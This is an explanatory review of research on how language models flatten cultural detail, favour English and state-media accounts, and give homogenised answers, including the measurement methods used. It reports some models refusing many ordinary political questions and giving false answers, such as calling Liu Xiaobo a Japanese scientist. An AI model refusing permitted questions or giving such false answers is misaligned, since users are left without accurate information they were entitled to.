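# How Large Language Models Flatten Cultural Knowledge and Steer Users Toward Dominant Narratives

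## What cultural flattening means and how it is measured

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and the autocomplete in many email and word-processing tools. When people use them to learn how others live or to write about their own lives, the text can lose a culture's specific details and the variety within it. Researchers call this loss cultural flattening, and it can happen even when every statement in the text is true.

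A description of a culture can be flattened without containing any errors. One description of Diwali, a Hindu festival in October or November, might say that a family worships the goddess Lakshmi, lights its house with earthen lamps and honours its cows. Another might say that Diwali is a time of lights, sweets and family. The second description is accurate, but it would also fit Christmas. These examples simplify two essays by Indian participants in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), the second of which was written with a model's autocomplete. That essay still mentioned oil lamps and fireworks, but not worship.

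Cultural misrepresentation means saying something about a culture that its members judge wrong, stereotyped or out of place, such as a Diwali story in which the family decorates a fir tree. Twenty stories that each make a different mistake of this kind might look varied, but they would still misrepresent the culture. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) therefore score a model's survey answers separately for closeness to real people's answers and for variety between countries. They warn that more variety does not by itself mean more realism. The two scores can also move in opposite directions. Further training one version of the model Gemma-2 on survey data raised closeness by about two points out of 100 but reduced variety from 17.5 to 0.5, compared with 37.9 among the human respondents.

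Stereotypes are misleading as well as flat. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) treats a stereotype as a narrow picture whose few remaining details are clichés. Under this definition, a flat text need not be a stereotype. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) describes a related fault called misportrayal, in which a model playing a member of a group writes what outsiders imagine that member would think. For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote about not being able to see the crowds at the border.

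Homogenisation means that texts by different people or models become more alike than they would otherwise be, so a reader cannot detect it from a single text. In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026), models adapted maths word problems to local settings. The individual problems often looked suitably local, but the same names, foods and places recurred across the collection. Texts can also converge without harming any culture. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked models ten times for a proof that there are infinitely many primes and got Euclid's every time, although mathematicians know at least 200 proofs. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) argues that the term is meaningful only once someone specifies which differences matter. For example, a linguist may see a loss in a hundred office emails that share the same greeting,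 while the person answering them may welcome the uniformity.

A dominant narrative is the account of a people, event or practice that is most widely published or most strongly backed. Other people, including those it describes, may hold different accounts. It is often Western and in English, but it doesn't have to be; a north Indian account of a festival can crowd out a Tamil one. A dominant narrative can also be detailed and accurate, such as a long official history that leaves out how the villagers in it remember the same years. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani et al., 2025) uses Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's phrase "single story" for a dominant narrative that is also flattened, so that one simple account is applied to a whole group. The paper distinguishes this erasure by simplification from erasure by omission. A travel assistant that never recommends a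 West African city erases by omission, even if it says nothing simplistic or false about West Africa.

### How a model comes to produce a text

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They collect many documents, split them into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the model until it gives high probability to the token that comes next. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) notes that much older programs, which simply counted word sequences, were built to do the same. The training data excludes anything that nobody wrote down, or that appeared only in languages or on sites the developers did not collect. The documents they did collect are seldom labeled with the author's background. Wang and colleagues argue that a text which names a group is therefore at least as likely to come from outsiders as from members, and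 that training for the most likely text works against minority views within the group.

Their point about likely text needs a qualification, because a perfect predictor would keep rare customs at their rare share. The training score is best when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the documents. Suppose that 90 of 100 documents about Diwali at home go on to mention lamps and ten go on to the worship of cows. A well-fitted model gives these continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The output then depends on sampling, the step at which the software picks one continuation. If it always picks the most likely one, it never mentions cow worship. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely continuations. At a temperature of 1, cow worship keeps its 10 per cent share. At 0.5, the software in effect squares both probabilities and rescales them, which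 reduces that share to about 1.2 per cent. At 2, the share rises to 25 per cent, but rare mistakes also become more common.

Before release, developers use examples and ratings to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training. The people who write the examples and rate the answers follow a particular idea of what a good answer is. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* reports the view of the psychologist Yalda Daryani and her co-authors that companies hire raters from many countries but train them to apply standard Western criteria. Post-training can also narrow the range of answers a model gives. Some applications then add retrieval, in which the model answers from documents found by a search as well as from what it learned in training. If the search returns mostly English-language travel sites, the answer reflects how those sites present the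 facts as well as the facts themselves.

The company behind an application usually also adds hidden instructions to the user's request. For their autocomplete, Agarwal and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to give suggestions of at most ten words that fitted the sentence and the essay topic. The instructions did not mention the writer's country, though they could have done so through cultural prompting, which means instructing a model to answer as, or for, a person from a named culture. Urman and colleagues describe a heavier intervention in commercial image generators, where a language model rewrites the request before the image model receives it. People using the web versions cannot see the new wording and usually cannot turn the rewriting off. A request for "a living room in Italy" may therefore reach the image model with details that the user never asked for.

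A model's output alone does not show where a cultural detail was lost. The detail may be missing from the training documents, or the model may have learned it but fail to express it. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of mythological knowledge in 18 open models, attributes most of the loss to the second cause. *Position* (2026) argues that better tests of finished models will therefore not be enough, and calls for studies that connect particular training choices to their cultural effects.

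### What stands for "culture"

Hardly any of this research measures culture directly. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 90 papers and found that none explicitly defined culture. Instead, the papers used proxies for it. A geographical region was the proxy in 37, a language in 35, and both in 17, while a few used a religion, an ethnic group or some other community. According to *Cultural Authenticity* (2026), the boundary most often used is the national border. Language is no more precise a proxy. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that English speakers do not share one set of values and that the Nordic countries express one culture in several languages.

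Countries are convenient units of comparison because surveys and recruitment sites already sort people by them, but they can hide large regional differences in a place like India. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) put 611 questions about everyday life to 25 people, five from each of five Indian regions. They accepted an answer for a region when at least four of its five people agreed. All five regions had an accepted answer to only 132 questions, and they gave the same answer to 52 of those, or 39.4 per cent. When asked when shops most often offer discounts, the North, West and Centre answered Diwali, the South answered Diwali and Pongal (a harvest festival), and the East answered Durga Puja. The five regions shared an answer to 1.8 per cent of all the questions on festivals and rituals.

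Five people are a small sample for a region of India, and the matching was strict, so "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers, which lowers agreement. But the 39.4 per cent also excludes every question on which people within some region could not agree, which raises it. The broad result still seems sound, and it exposes a problem with testing. If the answer key for "India" holds the northern practice, a model that always returns that practice gets full marks, and flattening is scored as accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own labels, noting that research that treats "India" or "Africa" as one culture may itself contribute to erasure.

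More detailed categories would not solve every problem. Adilazuarda and colleagues point out that the choice of categories follows Western debates about diversity, so caste, for example, gets little attention. They also cite anthropology's distinction between thin description, which records what people do as seen from outside, and thick description, which adds people's own explanations of why they do it. A quiz question with one right answer can test only knowledge of the thin kind. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) objects to quizzes altogether, arguing that culture is something people enact, not a set of facts about them.

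### AI reliance and cosine similarity

The AI reliance score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of characters in a finished text that came from the model's suggestions. If a writer accepts 300 characters of suggestions, deletes or overwrites 88 of them, and ends with a 400-character essay, 212 of the model's characters remain and the score is 212/400, or 0.53. The matching procedure can miss some of the model's text when a writer edits the middle of a suggestion, so Agarwal and colleagues treat the score as a lower bound.

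The score measures only how much suggested text an essay contains. Accepting the word "pizza" adds five characters, or 0.0125 in a 400-character essay, even if that word determined what the whole essay is about. A writer who reads a suggestion, likes it and types the idea in her own words may add nothing to the score.

Cosine similarity compares whole texts. A separate model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers (3,072 of them per essay in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment), in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. One can think of each list as an arrow. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

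cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions. For example, the lists (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) give 0.6. For a group of writers, researchers average the results over all pairs of essays, so 24 essays on one topic make 276 comparisons.

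A higher average similarity can show that texts have become more alike, but not which group's writing changed. Similarity is symmetric, so a rise between Indian and American essays could mean that Indians wrote more like Americans, Americans wrote more like Indians, or both wrote more like the model. To find the direction of the change, Agarwal and colleagues also had to compare assisted essays from one country with unassisted essays from the other.

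It is also unclear what kind of similarity a score measures. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) found that embeddings were best at telling subjects apart, but simple word frequencies were better at telling authors apart, so an embedding score may barely register a change of voice. This matters particularly for rewriting tools. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) reports rewritten texts that stayed close to the originals in meaning but lost honorifics and other cultural markers, so a high similarity score doesn't prove that a rewrite kept them.

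Similarity scores also depend on the embedding model and can change with text length. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. With the embedding model DeBERTa, average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150, even though the authors and topics stayed the same. With another model, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. A similarity of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model made the embeddings and what score two random texts get with that model. Shared topics also raise similarity, as when comments become more alike in the week of a big news event.

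Studies that follow a website over several years are the most exposed to these faults. Randomised experiments are much less so, because they assign the model's help at random and have everyone write on the same topics. Liu and Shu reviewed 14 studies that compared groups at a single time using commercial embedding services or models made for judging similarity, and rated none at serious risk. The four groups in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment also wrote essays of similar length.

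### Over-reliance and sensible use

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets out the usual definitions. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is the ability to tell the two kinds of advice apart and act accordingly. A high AI reliance score therefore does not by itself make a writer over-reliant. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that over-reliance is behaviour, not a feeling of trust, because people may also rely on a system to save time. They also distinguish it from dependence, a lasting habit of handing one's thinking to the tool.

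Such definitions suit medicine or programming, where someone can check the answer, but an essay about a festival has no single correct answer. A more workable definition for cultural writing is accepting a model's output where the user's own knowledge or judgement would have served better. Onboarding, meaning what users see or learn about a system before using it, might help them notice when this happens, though in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment it was a short tutorial on how to accept and reject suggestions.

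Two writers can both score 0.53 when only one of them has over-relied on suggestions. Suppose the first wants time off and accepts "I am writing to request a two-week leave", which she was about to type. The second sat down to describe her family's worship of Lakshmi, accepted "the lights and sweets" because it was there, and never got back to the worship. The count of accepted characters is the same for both, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to ask the writers what they meant to say or find out what people like them write without help.

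## Whose account of a country language models give

Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar country usually can't tell what the answer leaves out. Researchers can get some idea by collecting many answers on the same topic and comparing their claims with those in other sources. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) did this with 27 models and 155 topics. Thirty of the topics are general, such as democracy or nuclear weapons. The other 125 are people and events from 12 countries, including the Falklands War, K-pop and the Soweto uprising.

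The study measures epistemic diversity, the variety of claims about the world in a set of texts. Its motivation is the fear of knowledge collapse, in which people who get their information through models end up sharing a shrinking part of what humanity knows.

### How the diversity score works

Wright and colleagues used 200 request templates, such as "write me an essay about" followed by the topic. Each model answered all 200 on every topic, once from its training alone and once with retrieval. This produced about 1.7 million answers, all in English, which another model then split into about 70 million individual claims.

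Next, a program grouped the claims by meaning, putting two together if each implied the other, as "the Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall came down" do. Cosine similarity would have been too crude, because the statements that Claude Shannon is, and is not, the father of information theory have a similarity of 0.94. In an automated check, about 14 per cent of the leftover claims belonged in a group that the program had not put them in. These misses make a text look more varied than it is. The problem may be worse for web pages, because their many writers word the same fact in different ways.

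The last step turns the groups into a number. A simple count of groups would give a claim that appears once the same weight as one that appears in every answer. Wright and colleagues used Hill-Shannon diversity instead, a formula that ecologists apply to species:

D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is one group's share of all the claims, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose a model makes four different claims about a festival, with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first contributes 0.7 × 0.357, or 0.250, and each of the others contributes 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.230. The total is 0.940, and exp(0.940) is about 2.6, so the model's answers are about as varied as if they drew on 2.6 equally common claims. Four equally common claims would score exactly 4, and a score twice as high means twice the variety.

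Sample size can distort the score. If one model can produce 50 different claims about the Falklands War and another can produce 5,000, a sample of 1,000 claims from each will contain nearly everything from the first but miss many of the second's rarer claims, so the gap between the two will look too small. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated each sample's coverage, roughly the chance that the next claim would fall into a group they had already seen. The estimate depends mainly on how many claims occur only once. If 200 of 1,000 claims occur only once, coverage is about 80 per cent. For each topic, the researchers then removed claims from the better-covered samples until every sample's coverage matched the lowest.

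### More variety than in 2022, less than a Google search

Diversity rose in most model families between late 2022 and 2025. GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen models were the exception. But no model matched the baseline, the first 40 pages Google returned for the name of the topic. Those pages scored 3,110 on average, and GPT-5, the best model, scored 2,621. The true gap is probably larger, because the search results often had lower coverage than the models and so missed more of their own rare claims.

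The search results were 18.7 per cent more diverse than GPT-5's output (3,110 against 2,621). The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reverses the comparison and describes GPT-5's information as at least 18.7 per cent less varied than Google's. The correct figure for that comparison is 15.7 per cent, because the difference of 489 should be divided by Google's 3,110 rather than GPT-5's 2,621.

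The study compares 40 web pages with the answers to 200 requests, so it concerns what many people would see collectively. Hardly anyone reads 40 pages, and a person who opens only the top result may learn less than they would from one good chatbot answer, but the study did not test this.

The score measures variety and ignores accuracy, which makes two of the results hard to interpret. Small models scored about 220 points higher than medium-sized ones, and large models about 190 points lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material. But small models also usually make more factual errors, which can raise the score. Similarly, without retrieval, answers were more varied for topics from Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil than for topics from elsewhere, which could reflect either extensive knowledge of those countries or guesswork.

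Retrieval added about 650 points on average to a starting level of about 940. General topics and topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained more than those from the other countries. Wright and colleagues ran all their searches from the US region, and retrieval helped more when those searches found varied pages about a country than when they found little (the correlation was 0.73). Searches from Addis Ababa or Seoul might have distributed the benefit differently.

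### English and local versions of the same history

A varied answer can still draw on one country's version of events. To find out whose version the models gave, Wright and colleagues chose eight countries whose languages have large Wikipedias. GPT-5 split the English and local-language articles on each topic into claims and looked for matches in the models' answers, excluding answers that used retrieval. They then calculated the diversity of the matching claims alone. The English articles were better represented for five countries, and the difference for the other three was too small to be sure of. American topics were the best represented of all.

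One would expect this from models that learned mostly from English text, but Wright and colleagues did not examine the training data, and parts of their design favour English. The prompts were in English, which may bring out what a model learned in English. They also chose only topics whose English Wikipedia article had reached a minimum quality rating, which excluded events with a rich local article and a poor English one. Some of those events would presumably have widened the gap, but the choice also guaranteed that there was a decent English account for the models to repeat.

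Wikipedia is also a rough substitute for local knowledge. People from Spain and Mexico edit the Spanish-language articles about Argentina. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) mentions that China blocked the whole Chinese-language Wikipedia in 2015. Its articles are therefore an unreliable record of how people in mainland China see their own history. A custom that nobody has described in an encyclopedia is missing from both sides of the comparison.

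Tests with local facts give a more direct view of the training data. *MSQA* (2026) draws factual questions from local sources in several languages. A search found direct evidence in English for only 43 of its 913 non-English questions. Translating the questions into English and adding retrieval raised scores only modestly. On the French questions, CroissantLLM, which was trained with a focus on French, scored 13.1, while a general multilingual model of the same size scored 3.6. Both scores are low, and the models differ in more than their French, so this comparison is suggestive at best. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) reports that, for several languages, about 20 per cent of culture-related questions had their answer page only in the local Wikipedia. An application that searches only in English cannot find those pages, however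 capable its model is.

### The language of the question

In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from American, Chinese and European companies about 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one nation claims. They asked questions such as who invented the radio in 12 languages, and used a language model to record which claimants each of the 75,896 usable answers named.

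| Claimant | Language linked to the claim | Named when asked in that language | Named when asked in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Meucci (telephone) | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| Wright brothers (aeroplane) | English | 99% | 98% |
| Newton (calculus) | English | 100% | 100% |

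Models name the famous English-speaking claimants to an invention whatever language the question is in. They name the others much more often when asked in the claimant's own language, so a person who asks in English is the least likely to hear of them. Only 4.6 per cent of answers presented one inventor as settled fact, but the share was 23.6 per cent for insulin, where the rival claimants are Canada's Frederick Banting and Romania's Nicolae Paulescu. Users who already know of a dispute can make such answers less likely by naming two claimants in the question. Questions that did so received one-name answers 3.1 per cent of the time, compared with 11.2 per cent for open questions.

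Popov may appear in Russian because Russians have written more about him. Guey and colleagues tried to test this by accounting for the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question, and the language effect hardly changed. But Wikipedia is only a small part of a model's training data, so the explanation may still be right. The models also nearly always replied in the language of the question, so these data can't show whether the language of the question or of the reply made the difference. The languages tested were mostly European (nine of 12).

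Answers to history questions can also differ by language. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) compared the most common answer in each language with the consensus across all models and languages. Answers about Ottoman rule and the Holocaust in Romania nearly agreed across languages. On a statement about the communist leader Nicolae Ceaușescu, agreement with the consensus was only 0.15 in Russian, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Hungarian, it was 0.38 on the population history of Transylvania, a region that Hungary once ruled.

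An account in a local language may reflect what a government promoted rather than what ordinary people there believe. Popov owes part of his fame to a Soviet campaign that established an annual holiday in his honor. A user who asks in Russian who invented the radio may get the account that campaign promoted instead of the Western one.

### State media in the training data

Governments still promote their own accounts, and much of this material is free to read online. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for Chinese state material in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. The study compared 189 million Chinese documents in the collection with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese authorities had scripted or selected. It found long overlaps in wording in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, about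 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the copied text in the training data.

To test whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open model, on Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news covering the same topics and dates, and a third on general web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, nearly 80 per cent of the first version's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after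 training on 64,000 scripted articles the model called China a democracy.

This experiment is the strongest evidence that state media can change a model's account, because the versions differed only in their extra training text. However, Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text, so it may have been easier to shift than a commercial model. The evidence for commercial models is indirect. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time, but saw no difference on questions unrelated to China. Waight and colleagues then extended the comparison to 37 other countries, each home to most speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to favour the government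 more than answers in English did. They found the same patterns with models that were current in 2026. The comparison shows that the two accounts differ, but not which is fairer, because English-language text also reflects particular views of foreign governments.

A government can influence a model's training data more in languages that have less other text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, traced state media in large web collections. These outlets supply only 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of the English pages, but the proportion of those pages that comes from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The latest jump probably has more to do with independent broadcasters than with governments, because many of these broadcasters have started to block the programs that collect web pages. State media make up a much larger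 share of the pages in some smaller languages, including 17.8 per cent in Uyghur and 7.8 per cent in Belarusian. They also make up 6.8 per cent in Māori, but those outlets are editorially independent and give models more Māori text to learn from.

Some developers try to correct the imbalance. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian web text on subjects such as LGBT rights, where Russian law suppresses one side of the argument. Filtering can reduce the weight of the official view, but it can't restore what people were afraid to publish.

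Text published on the web does not always end up in a model. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted pages from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. The English-language site had 37 pages there in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. To test what a model had absorbed, DFRLab gave an open Llama model the first sentence of an article and let it continue. The model reproduced almost word for word a piece by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, but nothing from another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. The model's training data ended in 2023, too early for a proper test of Pravda itself.

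### Retrieval from one side of a dispute

An application that retrieves documents for a language model can repeat a government's account even if the model's training data contained little of it. Li and colleagues asked four models, in the languages of the rival claimants, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and supplied state media articles as sources. In one condition, each question retrieved only articles from the country whose language it used, so a question in Russian, for example, retrieved only Russian outlets. The answers then diverged between languages, most of all when the articles were ones that each country publishes in English for foreigners. The answers became more consistent when the models received articles from all the claimants together.

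The models did not become more accurate by the study's measure, which was agreement with Wikipedia. State media lowered that agreement in eight of 16 conditions. Retrieval from Wikipedia raised it in seven of eight, which is unsurprising given that measure. The study tested GPT-4o and other models of its generation or older, so the effect may be a different size in newer models.

People do not normally restrict a search to one government's outlets, and ordinary chatbots do much better. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) tested four popular chatbots with 13 prompts based on Kremlin claims and collected 416 answers. Only 5 per cent supported the false claim, and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site. Almost all the citations came in answers to very narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered, a gap called a data void. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) found that almost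 a fifth of chatbot answers about the invasion of Ukraine cited sources attributed to the Russian state. That study looked beyond the Pravda network, and an answer can cite a source in order to dispute it, so the two results are compatible.

Data voids may also affect minor cultural topics. If only a tourism ministry has written about a village festival, a chatbot that searches the web will probably give the ministry's version, even if no one has tried to manipulate the chatbot.

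### Models from Chinese companies

In China, the state also regulates the models themselves. Rules from 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and many must pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the questions, and the American models refused at most 2.8 per cent. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

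Company compliance with the rules fits this pattern better than censored training data alone, though Pan and Xu's study can't prove that the rules caused the refusals. Training data could explain part of the gap, since critical texts are scarce on the Chinese web. But if it explained everything, switching to English should remove most of the gap, and Pan and Xu found that the language of the question mattered much less than the country where the company had built the model. The gap also shrank on less sensitive questions, so a general lack of skill is an unlikely cause.

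The language of the prompt still makes a large difference in some models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26 per cent of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Asking in English helps less on questions about Taiwan. All six Chinese models failed the test in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), and two scored zero out of ten in both languages. Scores on a disputed question of sovereignty partly reflect the views of whoever wrote the answer key, but the key alone is unlikely to explain such uniform results.

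The official account can also displace other countries' accounts of themselves. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) put the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan to four Chinese models. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and moved on to the leadership of the Communist Party of China. On the ten topics where such answers were most common, Chinese positions replaced much of the answer in 24 per cent of English replies and 59 per cent of Mandarin replies. Qwen's rate was roughly 14 per cent in both languages.

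CEIAS asked each question once, used Claude to score the answers and reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts. The choice of host can affect a model's answers. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 differed from mostly Western models on topics sensitive in China, while a copy on Amazon's cloud did not. But CEIAS cites another study that found censorship in copies of DeepSeek-R1 running on researchers' own machines, so hosting probably doesn't explain everything.

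The four models answered CEIAS's questions about food, geography and culture normally for most countries, but Taiwan was the exception. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first called the island an inalienable part of China, then described its food as part of Chinese cuisine.

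## Why models give similar answers to open questions

Many requests to chatbots, such as those for a bedtime story, a slogan or a metaphor, have a wide range of good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much of that range language models use. They used GPT-4o to select 26,070 open-ended English requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The main experiment used 100 of these, after people had checked that each was open-ended.

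The researchers tested more than 70 models, and the paper reports 25 of them in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1, with only the least likely tokens excluded. For each model and request, the researchers averaged the cosine similarity over all 1,225 pairs of answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases.

Answers from different models were almost as close, with average similarity scores of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from competing companies in China and the United States, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". A user who finds one chatbot's answer stale may therefore get a similar answer from another.

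### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format, so even if their ideas had nothing in common, their similarity would be well above the 0.1 to 0.2 found between answers to unrelated requests. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, took answers from the original study and paired those that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do repeat ideas, though less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

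The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map of the answers, Jiang and colleagues saw a large group that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained answers from 43 of the study's models and had another language model list the comparisons in each answer. The river appeared in 90.2 per cent of the answers, the thief in 4.5 per cent and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. The river was therefore even more dominant than it appeared on the map, although the models also produced many uncommon comparisons. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

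Neither study shows that people would give more varied answers than models. The river is a very old metaphor for time, and human writers might choose it almost as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this with a small group of online workers, but dropped the results because they suspected most of the submissions came from language models.

Newer models also show this similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues collected new metaphors from 15 models, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Metaphors from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, close to the original result, although this average combines old and new models and can hide differences between them.

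This kind of repetition can flatten cultures even when the request names a specific one. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o mini wrote 11,800 stories for 236 nationalities. Nearly all had the same plot, in which the main character reconnects with a small community and peacefully settles a minor conflict.

### How a taste for familiar text narrows the answers

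Jiang and colleagues did not settle the cause, which could be shared training documents, post-training, or training one model on text written by another. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that much of the similarity comes from the people who rate answers during post-training. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have seen before and tend to believe text that is easy to read. Raters with these tendencies would score familiar answers slightly higher than equally good unfamiliar ones, which Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias.

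Developers often use such ratings to train a reward model, a program that scores answers as a rater would. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Zhang and colleagues write the score as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the request, y is an answer, and r_true is how well the answer really does the job. The probability that the model gave this answer before reward training, p(y | x), stands for how typical the answer is. α sets the size of the bonus for typical text, and ε is noise that depends only on the request.

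Training for the highest score alone could push a model into strange text that happens to fool the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original probabilities, with a weight β. Mathematicians know the best solution to this combined problem:

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The new probability q is proportional to the old one multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Once the first formula replaces r in the second, the typicality bonus contributes exp(α log p / β), which is the same as p raised to the power α/β. The noise term is equal for all answers to a request, so it cancels. This leaves

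q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them and cancels too. Their new probabilities are then the old ones raised to the power γ and rescaled to add up to 1. If raters favour typical text at all, α is positive and γ is above 1.

Suppose a model has three equally good ways to begin a story about a festival, with probabilities of 60, 25 and 15 per cent. If α equals β, the power is 2. The squared probabilities are 0.36, 0.0625 and 0.0225, which add up to 0.445. Dividing each by this total gives about 81, 14 and 5 per cent. With a power of 4, the first opening would reach 97 per cent and the third would almost vanish, even if no rater disliked it.

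A temperature of 0.5 also squared the probabilities in the earlier Diwali example about cow worship, but here the change is part of the model. A higher temperature can't neatly reverse it, because temperature acts on one token at a time and high settings tend to produce incoherent text. Even when Jiang and colleagues used a temperature of 2 with min-p, a filter that removes very unlikely tokens, 61.2 per cent of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

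The derivation assumes that the bonus is proportional to the logarithm of the old probability and that training reaches the best solution. Its simple result also requires answers of equal or nearly equal quality, which is plausible for jokes and stories but less so for medical advice. Even without typicality bias (α = 0), a small β can narrow the range of answers, because the factor exp(r_true / β) turns tiny differences in quality into large differences in probability.

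To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public set of rated answers. They formed 6,874 pairs in which raters had judged two answers to the same request equally correct, and checked whether the more typical answer got the higher mark for helpfulness. They measured typicality with two large models that had not been post-trained. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, both far too large to be due to chance.

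However, one of two equally correct answers may still be clearer or better organised. Clear text is often more predictable, so part of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for good writing. The estimates also can't give the power γ for any commercial model, because γ depends on the β its developer chose.

Reward models may also narrow the range of answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements of each answer and found that reward models agreed with people less when people considered the answers about equally good. Some of that drop is expected, since correlations usually shrink when scores are close together. But if a reward model scores one of several equally good answers higher, training will push the language model toward that answer.

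### Models before and after post-training

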